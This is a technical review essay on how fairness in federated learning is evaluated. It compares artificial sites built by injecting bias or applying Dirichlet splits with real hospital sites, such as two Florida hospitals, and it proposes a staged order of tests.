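Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, studied whether a site gains from joining a federation, rather than training its own model, when the federation corrects for an attribute other than the one that matters most at that site. They used the same census survey for two tasks, predicting income (1,664,500 records) and employment (3,236,107 records), and chose 20 of the 51 sites, with at most 20,000 training records each. They removed records to give ten sites a large gap between women and men, and the other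 ten a large gap between married and unmarried people. The models could not use sex, marital status or race as inputs.

Corbucci and colleagues trained two models on each site's own data: an ordinary logistic regression and a model corrected for the attribute with the larger gap. They compared these with federations using PUFFLE, reweighing or FedMinMax, which trains the shared model to perform as well as possible for the group on which it performs worst. They ran each federation twice, correcting once for sex and once for marital status.

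Sites with a large sex gap consistently ended up with a smaller gap than their ordinary local model had. On the employment data, this happened at every such site in six of seven comparisons. The pattern was similar but weaker for marital status. When the federation corrected for the other attribute, the gap often grew.

The corrected local models were harder to beat, and most sites gained more fairness by correcting their own model than by joining a federation. More sites gained accuracy than fairness by joining. Corbucci and colleagues therefore recommend that a site always compare the shared model with a fair model of its own. Their census sites had up to 20,000 training records, enough for a good local model. A clinic with a few hundred patients would have a weaker local model, so it might gain more by joining.

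Results on both datasets complicate the advice to join a federation with matching aims. On the income data, correcting for marital status usually reduced both gaps more than correcting for sex. On the employment data, sites benefited more from the marital-status correction in five of six comparisons. Corbucci and colleagues suggest that sites with a large sex gap also had a considerable marital-status gap, so correcting one affected the other, but they did not test this. They note that many of the differences were small and that a site should look for a margin of benefit, not just any improvement.

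They then put the two sets of ten sites in separate federations, each correcting for its own attribute. On the income data, this reduced the gaps on both attributes but lowered accuracy slightly. On the employment data, it helped the sites with a sex gap but not those with a marital gap, and accuracy rose slightly. This approach requires each site to know its own bias and reveal that sensitive information to the other sites or the server. A small site may not be able to measure its bias reliably.

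### The objection that injected bias is arbitrary

Taik and colleagues argue that artificial sites obscure the social setting in which fairness matters. They found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested their fairness methods on data specific to the field of application. A further objection to injected bias is that the researcher chooses the bias as well as the sites. Heilmann and colleagues, for example, arrived at a drop rate of 0.6 for Missouri by raising the rate until the state passed a threshold they had set, not by observing anything in the state.

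They reply that the benchmark is a stress test. Because real federated data with conflicting biases are rare, they want researchers to see how a method performs in the worst case before anyone deploys it. They stress that the altered data no longer represent the states' populations, and strongly advise against using the data for anything except developing and testing methods. They also kept the racial categories separate in the value-bias data, partly because they considered it inappropriate to introduce bias into groups that have not historically faced it.

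This is a good defence of using the benchmark to find weaknesses. If a method lowers the sex gap everywhere but raises the marital gap at half the sites, its developers have learned something useful, even though the sites are artificial. But it does not justify the broader conclusion that current methods are "insufficient in realistic scenarios", because the size of the harm depends on drop rates that nobody observed. It is also unclear which group the test puts under stress, since the direction of the census alterations is uncertain.

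Running the same methods on the 51 unaltered states would show how much of the result comes from the alterations. The gaps in those states would be smaller, but they would come from the survey itself. Some conflict between states probably existed before the alterations, because the procedure altered each state on the attribute where its gap was already larger.

Researchers can also create sites with conflicting biases without changing any records, by splitting the data on group and outcome, as Salazar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. Both methods preserve the pooled data, so any difference in results from an i.i.d. split must come from how the records are divided among sites. Dropping records also changes the pooled data, and relabelling makes some labels false. If the test records are relabelled too, an equalized odds gap measures errors against the false labels.

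Such splits are hard to build when sites must have conflicting biases on several attributes, because every combination of sex, race and outcome needs enough records at every site. Even with one attribute, Zhang and colleagues used only two sites for COMPAS so that they could measure the site gaps. FeDa4Fair avoids some of this difficulty by altering one group at a time. It also generates a datasheet with the settings behind each dataset, so other researchers can change the drop rates and see whether a method's ranking changes.

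## How well artificial sites represent real institutions

A researcher who splits one hospital's records into artificial sites can choose each site's mix of women and men or of Black and White patients, but the sites all share that hospital's equipment, staff and record-keeping. Real hospitals differ in these too, and the differences often go along with differences in who the patients are.

### What one hospital's records leave out

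Makhanov and colleagues could not get breast ultrasound images from separate institutions, so they divided one collection among eight artificial hospitals. They warn that such a division cannot reproduce scanner artefacts, demographic differences between populations or disagreement between the people who label the images.

Hospital records can differ in more ways, as two University of Florida hospitals show. Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, trained models on surgical patients in Gainesville and Jacksonville. With their data as an example, a split of one hospital's records leaves out:

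- Scanners and protocols: images from one department share its resolution and settings, so the model never meets a second machine.
- Labelling habits: one hospital's staff tend to apply the same criteria, while readers elsewhere may call the same scan healthy.
- Referral patterns: Jacksonville had notably few gastrointestinal and cancer operations, so patients of the same age and race came to the two hospitals for different reasons.
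- Missing data: 36% of Jacksonville's records lacked the code for the main procedure, against 5% in Gainesville.
- The relation between features and outcome: 40% of Jacksonville's patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, against 16% in Gainesville. Having Medicaid may therefore say something different about a patient's health in each city.

Researchers can imitate some of these differences. Makhanov and colleagues gave each artificial hospital its own range of brightness, contrast and rotation to stand for different scanners, which tests whether training still works when images look different. But the adjustments were unrelated to who the patients were, and a fairness gap could arise when the two are related, for example if one group mostly attends the hospital with the worst scanner.

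### When a gap between groups is a gap between hospitals

Suppose hospital A has a new scanner and mostly White patients, while hospital B has an old scanner and mostly Black patients. Each has 1,000 patients with a disease that a shared model is trained to detect.

| | White patients detected | Black patients detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 5 points |
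| Hospital B | 150 of 200 (75%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 5 points |
| Both | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 14 points |

The pooled gap between Black and White patients is 14 points, but Black and White patients at the same hospital differ by only 5. The other 9 points arise because most Black patients attend the hospital where the model misses more people of both races. Someone with the pooled records but no hospital column might attribute the whole gap to how the model handles race.

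A researcher could instead do a controlled split of hospital A's records, creating one mostly White site and one mostly Black site, all with images from the new scanner. Unless the skew changed the model, the model would still detect 90% of White patients and 85% of Black patients, and the pooled gap would be 5 points. The researcher could correctly conclude that moving patients between sites had no effect, but 5 points would be far too low as a forecast for the two real hospitals.

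Data from both hospitals would give the right total but not the reason detection is 15 points lower at hospital B. The old scanner could be the reason, but hospital B might also see patients earlier in the disease, when it is harder to detect, or label scans by stricter criteria. To test the scanner explanation alone, the researcher could degrade hospital A's images to the quality of hospital B's and see how far detection falls.

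The 14-point gap can be divided into 5 and 9 points only if both groups attend both hospitals. If all the White patients went to hospital A and all the Black patients to hospital B, the gap would be 20 points and neither hospital could compare the groups. The division also affects the choice of remedy. If the scanner were the only difference between the hospitals, replacing hospital B's old one would cut the pooled gap from 14 points to 5 and help its White patients too, whereas adjusting the model by race would leave the old scanner in place.

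### Two hospitals in Florida

The Florida study shows several of these differences occurring together. The figures describe the data that Ren and colleagues used for training.

| | Gainesville | Jacksonville |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39,582 | 14,846 |
| Mean age | 57 | 52 |
| African American | 14% | 35% |
| Medicaid | 16% | 40% |
| Main procedure code missing | 5% | 36% |
| More than 48 hours in intensive care | 29% | 24% |

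The data in two of these rows are enough to produce a difference between racial groups. Jacksonville treated about half of the African American patients but only 22% of the others. If codes were missing equally often for every race within each hospital, about 20% of African American patients in the combined data would lack a code, compared with 12% of other patients. A model that predicts badly without the code would then do worse for African American patients, even if it did not use race.

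The models transferred poorly between the hospitals. For predicting a long stay in intensive care, the Gainesville model had an AUC of 0.90 on Gainesville's patients and 0.82 on Jacksonville's. The Jacksonville model had an AUC of 0.89 on its own hospital's patients and 0.79 on Gainesville's. Ren and colleagues report that, among Jacksonville patients whom the Gainesville model misclassified and the federated model classified correctly, between 38% and 53% lacked a procedure code, depending on the type of error. They treat this as a key reason for the poor transfer. But 36% of all Jacksonville records lacked the code, so missing codes probably explain only part of the drop in AUC.

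The best federated model, trained with SCAFFOLD, which corrects for differences between sites, had an AUC of 0.90 for predicting long intensive-care stays in Gainesville and 0.87 in Jacksonville. A model trained only on Jacksonville's data did slightly better there, at 0.89. Gainesville supplied about three-quarters of the training surgeries. When Ren and colleagues cut Gainesville's training data to the size of Jacksonville's, the federated model reached 0.89 in Jacksonville but did markedly worse in Gainesville. Splitting Gainesville's patients into artificial sites could not have shown this trade-off between the two hospitals.

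Unlike most studies with real sites, this one also compares results by sex, race, age and type of surgery. The AUC did not differ significantly between African American and other patients for most complications. The exceptions were sepsis in Gainesville and death in hospital at both sites. The AUC also differed between women and men at both hospitals for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots. It varied more with age and type of surgery than with race. A model trained on the pooled records showed similar patterns, which suggests that most of the differences did not come from federated training.

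These results are only partly reassuring about race. A group's AUC does not measure whether a fixed threshold misses more ill patients in one group than in another. A difference may also be non-significant because there were too few cases. The two hospitals belong to one health system and supplied data through a shared repository, so independent institutions may well differ more.

### How rarely fairness studies use real sites

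Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness or bias in federated learning, which they found by searching a computer-science bibliography for work up to December 2024. Most of the papers split up existing datasets, and fewer than 10% used data specific to their field of application. Those on fairness between demographic groups often cite finance, justice or healthcare as motivation, then test on Adult, COMPAS or CelebA. Only one of them both started from a real application and tested its method on real federated data.

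Besides the choice of dataset, Taik and colleagues object that many experiments use a class with few examples to represent a disadvantaged group, although nothing about the class resembles the group's situation. The artificial sites also all have the same resources and reasons to take part. In a real federation, a small clinic may lack the computers or staff to stay in, and its patients then disappear from the training data.

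The review acknowledges that it relies on one bibliography, leaves out papers its authors could not access and depends on their judgement in sorting the rest. Its search terms would also miss a clinical study that reports results by race without mentioning fairness or bias in its title.

Medical reviews suggest that such studies are rare too. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies, of which nine used data from real sites, five used pseudo-sites and eight relied mainly on simulation. None explicitly reported a formal fairness or subgroup analysis. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) covers 38 studies that discuss ethical questions. Of these, 32 address fairness in some way, but only a few report use in clinical practice, and only four consider combinations of attributes, such as race and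 sex together. Rahman and colleagues cite a broader review of 612 healthcare studies, of which 5.2% involved a real-life application.

Fairness studies usually have demographic labels but use artificial sites, and most studies of real sites don't report results by demographic group. Hospitals that already run federated models could fill much of this gap by publishing error rates and counts for each group at each site, which would require no new training.

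### Why simulation is still useful

Taik and colleagues accept that artificial sites give researchers control and make experiments repeatable. In the example of hospitals A and B, only a controlled split could show that changing the group proportions had no effect of its own. Other researchers can rebuild a split of public data exactly, but they usually cannot get the records from a working federation.

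Simulation also lets researchers study situations that are too rare to study otherwise. A study of the Gainesville and Jacksonville hospitals observes only one arrangement of sites. A researcher with one dataset can divide it among artificial sites in a hundred different ways, including one that leaves a site with no women, and see how often a method fails. Finding a failure this way harms no patients and costs far less than finding it after hospitals have agreed contracts and installed software.

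### Sampling towards a known population

*A robust sampling technique for realistic distribution simulation in federated learning* (Hoepp, Rist and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to make artificial sites resemble populations that researchers know something about. The paper's model estimates a patient's weight and height from a depth camera above a CT scanner, which helps staff choose the dose of contrast agent. Average weight and height differ a lot between countries, but all 2,078 images came from Europe.

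The method works as follows:

1. Choose a mean and a standard deviation for each site, for example from national statistics.
2. Shuffle the patients.
3. Take one patient at a time, calculate the cost of adding that patient to each site, and pick the site with the lowest cost.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle, 30 times in the main experiment, and keep the cheapest division.

The cost has two parts. To measure how far a site is from its target, the method divides the range of weights and heights into bins and compares the observed frequency O in each bin with the expected frequency E:

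χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The method then adds up the sites' χ² values and divides by (1 − G)², where G is the Gini coefficient of the site sizes. With two sites, G is the difference between their sizes divided by the total. Sites with 60% and 40% of the patients have G = 0.2, which raises the result by 56%. Lower results are better, so the method favours sites of similar size.

The patient data restrict which site targets are possible. If every patient is assigned to a site, the site means, weighted by size, must average to the overall mean, and the variance within sites plus the variance between them must equal the overall variance. The patients' mean weight was 79.9 kg, with a standard deviation of 18.7 kg. Hoepp and colleagues aimed for one site about 10 kg above that mean and one about 10 kg below it. If the sites had equal sizes and equal spreads, each would need a standard deviation of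 √(18.7² − 10²) = 15.8 kg. The height targets were about 5 cm above and below the mean height. The two sites were meant to differ by about 20 kg and 10 cm, close to the difference between German and Nigerian men in the national figures that Hoepp and colleagues quote.

They tested each model on the same randomly chosen fifth of the patients, which they had set aside before making the sites.

| Training data | Average weight error | Average height error |
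|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 6.75 kg | 4.96 cm |
| Two random sites | 6.52 kg | 5.08 cm |
| Two sampled sites | 8.17 kg | 6.54 cm |

Error was 25.3% higher for weight and 28.7% higher for height with the sampled sites than with the random sites. Hoepp and colleagues also tried the simplest split, with everyone above the median weight or height at one site and everyone below it at the other. The shared model then mostly predicted values near the middle, which made it useless for the measure they had split on. A researcher who tested only the median split would conclude that federated learning cannot do this task.

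The sampled sites are an improvement, but they may still be unrealistic. When Hoepp and colleagues sampled on weight alone, the sites matched their targets well, with Bhattacharyya distances of 0.08 and 0.02 (0 is a perfect match). When they sampled on weight and height together, the distances were 0.58 and 1.26. A distance of 1.26 means the tall, heavy site overlapped its target by only about 28%, although sparse bins may account for some of the mismatch.

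The sampling also ignores sex. Women are lighter and shorter than men on average, so the light, short site probably contains mostly European women, whereas a Nigerian hospital would have patients of both sexes. Simulating a difference between countries may therefore have accidentally created demographic skew. Adding sex, age group or race to the targets could prevent this, since the method can sample on any recorded attribute. But each added attribute slows the calculation and leaves fewer patients in each bin. Going from one attribute to two raised the running time from about 20 minutes to 110.

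Hoepp and colleagues say that the source dataset must already represent the whole range of patients, and that they still need to compare their simulation with real sites. Until someone makes that comparison, the 25% increase shows how sensitive this model is to a difference of roughly that size, but does not predict the result for any particular pair of hospitals.

### Sites that come with the data

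Natural partitions keep the differences between sites that were present in the original data, including differences in size. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with each hospital's own model, federated training raised the AUC by an average of 0.06 for a neural network and 0.002 for logistic regression. The significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A benchmark with a few sites of equal size, such as FairFedMed-Oph, cannot show how the benefit varies with site size.

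Confounding also occurs with natural sites. *Multi-Cohort Federated Learning Shows Synergy in Mortality Prediction* (2025) includes models that estimate age from brain scans. Maastricht Study participants are younger than Rotterdam Study participants, more often have diabetes, and are less often women. The Maastricht model's average error was 4.7 years for its own test participants and 7.3 years for Rotterdam's. The Rotterdam model's was 4.2 years for its own and 6.5 years for Maastricht's. Because Rotterdam participants make up a larger share of the women than of the men in the combined data, a gap between the sexes could appear even if each model were equally accurate for women and men within each cohort.

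Some natural partitions capture only part of what separates real institutions. The census survey asks the same questions in every US state, so the partition Ezzeldin and colleagues used includes real differences between people but few of the differences in measurement found between hospitals. Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, divided hip and knee X-rays from one osteoarthritis study by acquisition site and reported, by race and sex, how accurately their models outlined the bones. In several configurations the federated models matched or beat the best centralised ones. Alam and colleagues still call the setup a simulation and say it needs checking at independent institutions. The sample is also small, with only 86 Black men among the 707 knee patients, or about 17 in a test set of one-fifth of the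 patients.

Rahman and colleagues' HIV study had 1,427 training participants from 13 European cities. To learn more from these natural sites, they regrouped the participants into fewer sites, either by sorting the cities by HIV prevalence or by dividing people at random. With two sites, the AUC was 0.577 for the sorted cities and 0.599 for the random division. Differences between the cities therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a test set of 249 HIV-positive people. To apply the same design to demographic groups, a researcher would need only to compare the gaps between groups under both divisions.

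### How strong the skew should be

Several studies described earlier test splits at α = 0.1. One way to compare these splits with real sites is the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 (the same mix at every site) to 1 (complete segregation).

In the Florida data, the index between African American and other patients is 0.26. For gender, it is 0.14 across the three sites of hospital nurses and nursing assistants that Ezzeldin and colleagues used. The extremes of their census partition are Hawaii (26% White) and Vermont (96% White). A federation of only those two states would have an index of 0.74 if they were the same size. The published split of Adult at α = 0.1 is more segregated than that, with an index of 0.94.

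The table shows the average index for Dirichlet splits that draw each group's shares separately, calculated from the formula for the distribution.

| α | 2 sites | 5 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

For two sites, α = 2 reproduces the Florida index on average. For five or 50 sites, matching it takes an α between 2 and 10. Individual draws vary a lot, especially with two sites. With two sites and α = 0.1, both groups end up mostly at the same site about half the time. It is therefore safer to choose a target index and keep only the draws close to it, or to set the proportions directly.

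How much skew is realistic also depends on the attribute. Women make up 50% of the patients in Gainesville and 49% in Jacksonville, and most general hospitals probably have a similar balance. Strong skew by sex suits special cases, such as a maternity hospital or the HIV study, which includes only men. Race, language and insurance vary much more between places. Simulations of ordinary hospitals should therefore use mild skew for sex and stronger skew for race.

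Extreme values are still useful as stress tests if the researcher reports them as such. But stronger demographic skew does not make up for the differences that a single-source split omits. The Gainesville model's AUC fell by 0.08 in Jacksonville, although the two hospitals differ only moderately in racial mix. The drop would probably have been much smaller at an artificial site with Jacksonville's racial mix but Gainesville's patients, codes and procedures.

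### A practical order of tests

Each test in the following order adds one source of difference, so a change in the gap between groups has fewer possible explanations.

1. Divide the records at random into sites of the planned sizes, and also train one model on the pooled records. A gap that already appears here does not come from skew.
2. Change only the group proportions, first to an index measured at real sites (about 0.1 to 0.3 in the examples above) and then to an extreme one. Repeat each with several draws, and test every model on the same patients.
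3. Add one difference at a time within groups, such as another outcome rate, lower image quality or missing fields. Published figures can set the size. For example, a researcher could delete procedure codes from 5% of the records at one site and 36% at another.
4. Train on natural sites with the records as collected, then on the same records divided at random, and compare the gaps.
5. Test the model at an institution that took no part in training, and publish the results by group.

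The third test needs some care because real codes do not go missing at random. If Jacksonville's staff omit the code mostly in emergencies, random deletion will understate the problem, since emergency patients are also at the highest risk. A researcher who has the pattern of missing codes from a real hospital should copy it, and one who does not should try several patterns.

For the last test, researchers with several centres can leave out each centre in turn, train on the rest and test on the one they left out. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026) used this method for models that predict outcomes for patients with anal cancer, and also tested them on an external cohort. The study had a sample size calculation and a plan registered beforehand. A fairness study should calculate the sample size it needs for its smallest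 demographic group.
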